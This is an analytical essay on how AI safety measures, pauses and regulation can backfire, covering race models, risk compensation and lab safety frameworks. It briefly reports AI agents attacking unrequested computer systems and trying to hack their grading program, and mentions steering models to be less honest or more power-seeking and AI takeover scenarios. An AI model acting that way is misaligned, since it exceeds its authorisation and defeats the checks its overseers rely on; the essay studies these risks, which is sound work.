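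Researchers can also edit a model's internal representations by finding patterns of activity that correspond to a trait such as honesty and strengthening them while the model runs. The same procedure can make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internals, which is available to the developer, anyone who steals the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight one. For a closed and well-guarded model, the people best placed to abuse this technique are its own designers, or a government that coerces them. Safety evaluations usually test what users could do with a model, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want them to also test what designers could do.

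They rate robustness research most favourably. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so that trick questions no longer get it to give dangerous help. This would make misuse harder without giving anyone a new way to change the model's goals. However, a perfectly robust system would be difficult to redirect, which is a problem if its developers chose its goals badly.

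Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give no numerical estimates. They conclude that some influential alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they call the matter speculative and add that alignment might be worth pursuing even if it always raised that risk. Arithmetic supports the last point. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% from misuse and, independently, 8% from misalignment. A technique that halved the misalignment risk would still lower total risk unless it raised the misuse risk above 13.75%. A reader can therefore accept everything in the paper and still want more alignment research, preferably of the kinds that prevent an AI takeover without giving operators finer control.

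### When fear of misuse becomes a reason to race

The two concerns can also conflict in a developer's strategy. The head of a laboratory may fear what a rival company or a foreign government would do with AGI, and sincerely believe that their own laboratory is the most responsible. Even without any secret ambition, they then have a reason to build AGI first, working as fast as possible in private and releasing only enough to fund the work. Someone who expects alignment to be hard would see this as close to the worst possible plan, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it.

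Racing may be almost the only issue on which the two concerns call for different actions. Outside audits, licences for developers, controls on chips and making models resistant to prompts designed to trick them all help against both dangers. The argument for racing also depends on the developer being confident that its intentions are good and its security is strong. If a laboratory expected spies to steal its models, the progress it made by racing would also help its rival.

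In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says that it wants to set an example that competitors feel pressure to follow. But he admits that the example works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He concludes that the example has prevented more harm than the speed has caused, but he does not measure either effect.

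### How a pause could backfire

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. That September, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a week of debate on the idea. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argued that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. Other opponents objected mainly to an indefinite pause and thought a brief one would be much less harmful. The main objections apply to different kinds of pause.

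A lasting global ban would become harder to enforce every year. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given model each year, after ten years the model needs about a thousandth as much. Inspectors who began by watching a few enormous data centres would end up watching universities and ordinary companies, bringing the world closer to the surveillance that Bostrom describes. A short pause would end before that much monitoring was needed. Biologists' voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 American moratorium on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous both ended within a few years. An AI pause could in principle do the same, though opponents fear that a general demand to stop, with no condition for restarting, would become a permanent ban.

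A ban on training large models could lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends, because companies might keep building chips and finding more efficient methods in the meantime. Suppose that the computing power available for a training run doubles every year, and that training efficiency does too. A developer that trains a new model every six months then doubles its effective computing power each time, and over two years it can study four models, each somewhat more capable than the last. If training stops for those two years and everything else continues, the next model can use sixteen times as much effective computing power as its predecessor. The powerful model arrives no later than it would have without the ban, but engineers have had no intermediate models to help them find its faults.

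This is a worst case. Investors would probably buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for larger models, and researchers discover many efficient methods by training large models. Regulators could also lift the limit in steps. If they let developers double their effective computing power every six months after the pause, the four intermediate stages would return and the most capable model would arrive two years later than it otherwise would. The objection is therefore strong against a pause that ends abruptly but much weaker against one that regulators plan to lift gradually.

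A pause could hand the lead to a careless developer, because the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to observe it. A developer with a twelve-month lead can stop for six months and still be first, but if it stops for fifteen, a rival that never stopped will be three months ahead. The same holds between countries. Supporters of a pause mostly agreed, and concluded that it had to be international. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) backed a halt to large training runs through an agreement centred on countries and international corporations.

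Belrose thought a global pause highly unlikely. In an exchange over *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic suggested a temporary pause as a stop-gap until stronger international rules could be agreed. Belrose replied that the critic couldn't assume the rules would follow, and that without them the result might be worse than no pause at all. She was right to raise this, but whether a stop-gap is worth the risk depends on how likely agreement is and how much harm failure would do. Suppose a stop-gap that led to a global agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and one that failed would add 2 points. The stop-gap is then worth trying if the chance of agreement is better than one in six. If failure would add 10 points, the chance has to be better than one in two. The 2023 debate produced opinions about these numbers but nothing close to measurements.

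One commenter also objected to Belrose's framing, arguing that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who admits that AI carries a significant one should have to justify continuing to develop it, rather than justify stopping. This shifts the burden of proof, but a pause would still be a bad idea if it raised the risk.

Belrose also worried that alignment research would enter a "winter" during a pause. Without new systems to test their ideas on, she thought, researchers would settle into plausible but false theories. A reply came three years later from a developer who had agreed that pausing made little sense in 2023.

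### The pacing proposals of 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that at the time of the open letter, nobody had a good answer to what developers would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so Amodei compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn an almost endless amount from current models about how alignment goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

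Two developments had alarmed Amodei. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Researchers now have misbehaving systems to study, which largely answers the worry about a research winter, but the answer is complete only if what they learn also applies to the more capable systems that follow.

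In November Amodei outlined legislation to slow development without stopping it. Lifland (2026) quotes the outline and responds to it point by point in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei's proposal would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a training run or a release. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones.

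The waiting period is the most novel part, and it largely avoids the problem of accumulated computing power. Companies would keep training and selling models during the wait, so unused chips would not pile up and cause a sudden jump at the end. But the delay would be short. According to a model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive about four months later, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.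 Neither covers how much the extra months would improve safety.

Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic promised, as an experiment, that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Gould and Bostock's figure for a 14-day wait is 37 days. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. That estimate is based on modeling and may be slightly too low, but it illustrates how quickly a developer can make up a delay when only one part of its work stops.

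The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the lower speed from 50 to 85, and he wants the car to stop. But a company acting alone gives up little of its lead by waiting only briefly. Such a short wait does almost no harm, but it is also almost useless unless it persuades others to adopt a longer one.

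Lifland proposes a pause that accounts for the danger of losing the lead. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without falling behind. A rival's progress would therefore limit how long the pause could last, but would not be a reason against starting one. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so his plan depends almost entirely on the negotiation. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and his plan relies much more on what democratic countries can do among themselves.

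### Who gains from a rule, and whether it lowers risk

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. If the required assessments and tests cost $10 million per model, they would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar model and double the cost of a $10 million one.

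The effect depends on which models the rules cover. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's complaint about a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. A cutoff of 10²⁷ would spare most small developers. However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially open-weight ones. Exempting them would protect competition but allow some additional misuse, so choosing a threshold involves a tradeoff even if everyone has good motives.

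Some writers who don't oppose regulation are also suspicious of the plan's author. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics will see this as regulatory capture, because it means the leading companies keep their lead. But a rule has to protect commercial advantage in this way if it is to keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones.

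A rule can enrich the company that proposed it and still make people safer, so evidence that Anthropic would profit is a good reason to let someone else draft the details but is little help in judging how the rule would affect the risk of misalignment. The rule's effect on the market matters to total risk if it leaves the leading developers with fewer rivals able to expose or restrain them. A hospital that adapts a small model to summarise its records does not restrain Anthropic, but a developer a year behind the frontier might. For the charge of regulatory capture to be evidence of a countervailing risk, Sacks would need to show that the rule would drive out developers of that kind. Nobody can observe this yet, because Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026.

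Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list mandatory risk assessments by outsiders among the measures that probably reduce both takeover and misuse. They may well be right about those two risks, but Sacks's objection concerns competition and could still hold. Amodei proposes a power to block models, which would be open to the same favouritism as any central body that approves training. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects contested judgments anyway because risk assessment is still crude, but prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

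Sacks's alternative is product liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their products cause, without needing approval first. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, contrasts this with an approval regime and notes that strict European liability rules start on 9 December. Liability gives officials less discretion and needn't burden a small developer whose models hurt nobody. But it works poorly against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay for damage far beyond its assets, and payment can't reverse an AI takeover. This weakness matters less to someone who thinks such disasters unlikely, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks calls the fears about AI "a panic". Much of his disagreement with Amodei may therefore be about the size of the risk that regulation targets, since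 the side effects of regulation matter more to someone who sees less to prevent.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published shortly before Amodei's November plan, argue that AI executives and the industry's harshest critics both ignore how slowly institutions change. As a result, they say, the critics treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving existing arrangements becomes the goal. They give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They say these cars are safer than human drivers, so delaying them also harms people.

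Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to running AI research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. A waiting period might therefore slow a feedback loop that is weaker than Amodei believes, although AI can speed up a laboratory a good deal while people still choose the problems and check the results. Kapoor and colleagues want resilience at the centre of policy, so for them the value of two extra months would depend heavily on how people outside the AI companies used the time. If power companies and hospitals used it to repair their systems, a rule aimed at misalignment would also reduce the harm from misuse.

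## Mathematical models of racing and of safety rules that backfire

The dispute over pausing depends on how developers would respond to each other and to new rules. Researchers have built mathematical models of those responses since at least 2013. These models can't show how large a real effect would be, but building one makes the assumptions behind an argument explicit, and changing a single assumption sometimes reverses the result.

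### Cutting safety to win a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team's safety is 0.6, the AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

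A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's is 0.3 higher, and enmity is 0.5, so the follower values its own success at 1 and the leader's at 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it about a 30% chance of success, worth 0.3. Losing is worth the same, because the leader has a 60% chance of a success that the follower values at 0.5, so the follower has no reason to make the cut. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level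 of just under 0.5, which is worth more than the 0.4 it would get from losing. The leader therefore settles on a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose full safety.

The size of the lead varies from race to race. Averaging over all the possible leads, with µ set to 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

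| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more hostility between them. Surprisingly, it is least likely when teams don't know where they stand in the race. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes disaster more likely. Teams cut safety much more when they know that the race is close or that they are weak.

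Extra teams can also reduce the risk. When µ is 6, skill matters far more than cutting corners. In that case, if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Most of these results assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If customers paid more for safe products, or if safety research also made models more useful, careful teams would give up less and the race would be less dangerous. The model also covers only the first AI that anyone builds, so it leaves out the possibility of a slower, safer team helping to contain a reckless winner's system.

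### How a rival's attack changes the race

Suppose two countries are racing to build AGI and one uses AI to attack the other's power grid. The attack could make them more hostile to each other, or persuade both that the country behind is closer to catching up than they had thought. In the model, either change reduces safety. If the disaster in the model is a misaligned system escaping control, fear of further misuse by a rival raises the risk of misalignment.

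| What the attack does | Lead | Enmity | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 40% | 60% |
| Shrinks the perceived lead | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| Does both | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 40% | 73% |
| Raises enmity when the lead is secure | 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| Raises enmity when the race is almost tied | 0.03 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 94% | 96% |
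| Raises enmity but sets the follower back | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 40% | 33% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula. An attack does the most damage when the leader has a moderate lead and is still taking moderate care. A leader far enough ahead can ignore the provocation, and countries that have already abandoned most precautions have little left to cut. If the attack sabotages the follower's AI programme, the leader's longer lead can outweigh the extra hostility and make the race safer.

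It also matters which side becomes more hostile. The leader chooses its level of safety based on how tempted the follower is to overtake it, so in this example an attack that angers only the follower raises the risk from 40% to 60%, while one that angers only the leader leaves it unchanged.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people take more risks when they fear losing their place. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had higher immediate payoffs, but it increased the player's risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so participants' general taste for risk does not fully explain them.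 However, each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, whereas in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, one side's recklessness can destroy both.

Models disagree about whether such a shared danger would deter anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it doesn't, because a country faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it builds the system or lets its rival go first, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by letting countries regard catastrophe as worse than defeat. Racing still wins when the two are nearly level, but both countries prefer to pause when the danger is great enough. In the most favourable case, the front-runner loses nothing by being cautious and the laggard would destroy itself by racing. Much of this disagreement is about whether one country's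 restraint can prevent the catastrophe or only change who causes it.

### Whether rivals can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine that question with a model of two firms, each of which keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

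A firm whose rival has stopped will keep developing its technology as long as the percentage gain in profits exceeds the added risk of disaster. It continues if another month would raise profits by 3% at a 2% risk, and stops once another month would raise them by 2% at a 3% risk. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, competition won't push them past this point, because either can stop there knowing that the other will do the same. Competition may still carry the technology further than a monopolist would.

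The result depends on news of a stop travelling quickly. If it travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The result also depends on trust. Suppose each firm suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms might stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

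An attack could therefore be dangerous even if it changed neither the lead nor anyone's wish to win, because it might convince the victim that the attacker would never honour an agreement to stop. Secrecy would make this distrust worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and takes time and money from safety research.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms need information about each other to stop, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams are safest without it, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. Publishing test scores lets a rival see how close the race is, which may provoke it. An inspector who confirms that a company has stopped training gives its rival a reason to stop too. Even this kind of verification can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because with faster detection each firm loses less by waiting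 for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that improving detection can at first rule out an early stop, and make it possible again only when detection becomes fast enough.

A developer with no rivals would still face some pressure to build quickly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure for speed into impatience, the danger that each developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Merging the developers would end the contest, but an impatient monopolist might still move too fast. The paper also describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This supports the case for fewer projects, but only with respect to the danger from speed.

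### How safety work can lead to more capability

A developer with no rivals may still respond to safer methods by building something more dangerous. The forum post *notes on risk compensation* reduces this to two steps. People outside a laboratory do an amount of safety work, S, and the laboratory then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718, so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The laboratory values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + *k*, where *k* measures how much better life without AI would be than a catastrophe. It chooses C to maximise

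e^(−C/S) × (C + *k*).

As capability increases, the second factor rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + *k*) and the first falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The laboratory keeps adding capability until these rates are equal, at C = S − *k*. Substituting this into the survival formula gives a survival probability of e^(−1 + *k*/S).

If *k* is 0, the probability of survival is 37% however much safety work outsiders do, because the laboratory uses all of it to build more capable systems. If *k* is positive, which is more typical according to the post, extra safety work lowers the probability of survival once S exceeds *k*. The laboratory would rather have no AI than a very dangerous one, so it deploys nothing until safety work makes deployment attractive. In the post's comparison, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people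 would die in crashes.

Flying also shows that the simplest version of the model needs a limit on how much capability a laboratory can usefully deploy. Once planes were safe enough for general use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Suppose that *k* is 1 and outsiders double the safety work from 2 to 4. At first the laboratory chooses a capability of 1, and the risk is 39%. If it kept to that level, the extra work would cut the risk to 22%.

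| Most capability the laboratory can use | Capability after the extra safety work | Risk before | Risk after | Share of the benefit cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 22% | None |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 39% | 31% | About half |
| 2 | 2 | 39% | 39% | All |
| 3 or more | 3 | 39% | 53% | More than all |

Because the risk depends only on the ratio of capability to safety work, doubling the safety work reduces the risk if the laboratory less than doubles capability in response. Whether it does depends on how much the fear of an accident is holding the laboratory back. A commenter on the post doubted that AI developers were holding back much, in which case safety work would be "purely good in the straightforward way". The post's author agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time, but expected this to change if they could build systems that promised enormous benefits at a large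 risk. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run suggests that the change may have begun, though the restraint is still mild.

Mistaken beliefs can increase the risk. In the starting position above, a laboratory that thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have would choose a capability of 3 instead of 1, which would raise the risk from 39% to 78%. Research that helps developers judge the danger accurately may therefore help even where new safety techniques would not. The commenter also thought that evaluations and much technical research help developers agree about the risk, which makes the most optimistic one less likely to proceed alone.

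The post suggests making systems safer at the capability level developers already planned to deploy, without making much more capable systems equally attractive. Policymakers could also combine safety work with a cap on capability, which would enforce the first row of the table. The model exaggerates how quickly developers respond. Real developers take time to adjust, and safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. The post's author had no firm view on whether the effect is large for AI. Researchers have at least been able to test the classic claim that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

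### A weak standard on one part of the supply chain

A safety rule can backfire when it applies to only one of the companies that make a product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist company that trains a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The generalist sets an initial level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Each company's cost rises with the square of its own contribution, and the two share revenue that rises with the final level of safety.

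In the simplest case, revenue equals the final safety level and each company's cost is exactly the square of what it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

| Minimum standard | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
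| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.50. A standard of 0.38 is below that total, but it lets the generalist contribute nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone, so final safety falls by about a quarter. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing here, because the generalist would lose too much revenue by contributing nothing. A standard above 0.50 must raise safety if the companies stay in business, but if it applies only to the specialist, it can eliminate that company's profit.

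Requirements for both companies double the level of safety, and both earn more than without any rule. A simple promise could not have achieved this, because the specialist would have saved money by doing less once the generalist had contributed, but the law makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation, which is a more innocent explanation than regulatory capture. The model doesn't show which explanation fits a particular company.

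Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak standard for the specialist will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. The range of standards that backfire is wider when the generalist gets a larger share. The proof depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, unregulated companies would provide none, so no minimum standard could make the product less safe. The model is therefore most relevant to faults that customers notice, such as bad medical advice, and least relevant to a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

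Regulating only the uses of AI, to spare developers of general models, can also backfire. If a rule requires less of hospitals and banks than they already do, the model's developer could shift safety work onto them. The remedy is to set the standard above existing practice and apply part of it to the developer.

### When penalties for unsafe racing do harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the problem of an unnecessary rule. Pairs of developers race over a number of rounds towards a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers don't pay for precautions and move faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more. A regulator has some chance of catching unsafe developers, who then lose their earnings for that round.

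Suppose the prize is close and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. If both developers are safe, they share the prize, and we set each one's average earnings per unit of time to 1. If both are unsafe, they finish sooner, and each earns 1.5 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. With a 20% risk of setback, each earns 1.2, so racing is better for both, but with a 60% risk each earns only 0.6, so both would prefer safety. Yet if only one developer is unsafe, it wins the whole prize and earns an average of 1.2 even with a 60% risk, so each is tempted to be unsafe.

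For this speed, the model has three zones. Below a 33% risk of setback, enforcing safety makes the developers worse off. Between 33% and 78%, they race even though they would all do better by being safe, and regulation helps. Above 78%, they choose safety without regulation. When more than two teams compete, the middle zone grows because at least one of them is more likely to cut corners and win.

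The penalty in this model has almost no effect when the prize is close, because losing one round's earnings matters little compared with winning the race. To work in a short race, a rule would have to slow the unsafe developer or take away the prize. When the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more and monitoring becomes effective, but it can also make developers too cautious about small risks that would have been worth taking.

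That conclusion depends on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues measure the developers' average benefits. They also consider setbacks that hurt competitors, but they leave out the public. At a 20% risk of setback, racing adds 0.2 to each developer's earnings. If each setback also did more than 1 unit of harm to outsiders, the expected harm to them would exceed that gain. The finding that safety rules can do harm is therefore reasonable for a product that might fail and bankrupt its maker, but it does not apply to a system that might kill people outside the race.

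### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some developers take the race into account in their own policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

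Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk Anthropic added "would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set stricter conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

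The other clauses were vaguer. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version allowed the company to adjust the security around a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta treated a model as critically dangerous only if a threat could not occur without that model, while Microsoft and Amazon compared a model's dangerous abilities with those of tools already available. Such clauses had spread quickly. In 2023 Anthropic had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and it broadened the provision in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no similar clauses in their first frameworks and added them in 2025.

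The idea behind the clauses is sensible. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, blocking the request may inconvenience honest users without preventing an attack. But this reasoning holds only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that all of these conditions usually hold. They also note that companies struggle to measure their own models' abilities, let alone a competitor's, and that commercial pressure could bias the comparison.

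The idea fails more clearly for accidents and misalignment. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. The risk of losing control also adds up across companies, as it does across separate AGI projects. If six competitors matched a rival whose model had a 1% chance of escaping, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be 6.8%, even though each company had added only about one percentage point.

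In principle, such a clause could discourage recklessness. Han and colleagues include developers who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move, and in long races the threat of retaliation confines unsafe behaviour to cases where the risk is lower. But the threat deters a reckless company only if it expects retaliation to hurt it. A developer that cares little about safety may not mind if its rivals become careless, and might even welcome it if their safeguards were winning them customers. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its safeguards can weaken, but they can still weaken because the least careful company sets the reference point.

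The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company can lose market share by delaying a release for more testing, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run. The clauses show that companies had planned for this commercial pressure, which is weaker evidence than an actual case of a company lowering its safeguards because a competitor had.

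### One number for safety

Each of these models measures safety or danger with a single quantity. Armstrong and colleagues model one kind of disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh model one hazard, which comes from developing the technology rather than using it. Laufer and colleagues deliberately combine everything from physical injury to violations of civil liberties into one number. These models can show a safety measure failing or backfiring, but they can't show it replacing one danger with another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases various risks together, but it does so mainly in words and warns readers not to put much weight on the specific numbers in its tables.

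Armstrong and colleagues' model has no variable for what the winning team might do with its power, and this omission can make a policy look better than it is. In the model, a lone team has no reason to cut safety, so merging all the teams would eliminate the disaster. Even with two teams, raising the winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 40%, but it also raises the chance that one team controls a uniquely powerful AI from 40% to 60%. The change would be a mistake only if that team's rule were worse than the disaster. If it were half as bad, for example, the expected harm would still fall from 0.8 to 0.7, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1.

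Adding a second danger to the model of risk compensation can change whether safety work lowers total risk. Suppose the laboratory can use a capability of up to 1.8, and outsiders again double the safety work, all of it on misalignment. The laboratory raises capability from 1 to 1.8, and the risk of a misalignment catastrophe falls from 39% to 36%. Suppose also that the added capability raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 10% to 18%, and that the laboratory ignores this because other people would bear the harm. If the two risks are independent, total risk rises from 45% to 48%. If the capability limit were 1.5 and misuse risk rose only to 15%, total risk would fall to 42%. Whether total risk rises or falls depends on how much capability the laboratory adds in response to the safety work, and estimating that requires measurements of how people behave.

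## Measured side effects of safety measures in other fields

Governments have spent decades making cars, medicines, workplaces and power stations safer. Researchers in these fields can count deaths, so they can sometimes check whether a safety measure raised other risks and whether the harm exceeded the benefit. Some have tried to estimate how often this happens across many measures. Others have studied a single measure closely, which gives a firmer answer to a narrower question.

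### Attempts at a tally

Whipple said in 1985 that nobody knew how common shifts of risk were, but he suspected that the known cases were not the worst. He reasoned that if regulators miss side effects in prominent cases, they probably miss more in cases that few people analyse. His examples vary greatly in size. American regulators once considered recalling mid-sized General Motors cars to check a part in the axle. The danger from that part over a car's whole life was less than a tenth of the danger of driving a few miles, so the trip to the dealer was riskier than the fault. A French study of nine systems for controlling radioactive releases from nuclear plants found that eight exposed the workers who installed or monitored them to more radiation than they spared the public, in two cases 400 times as much.

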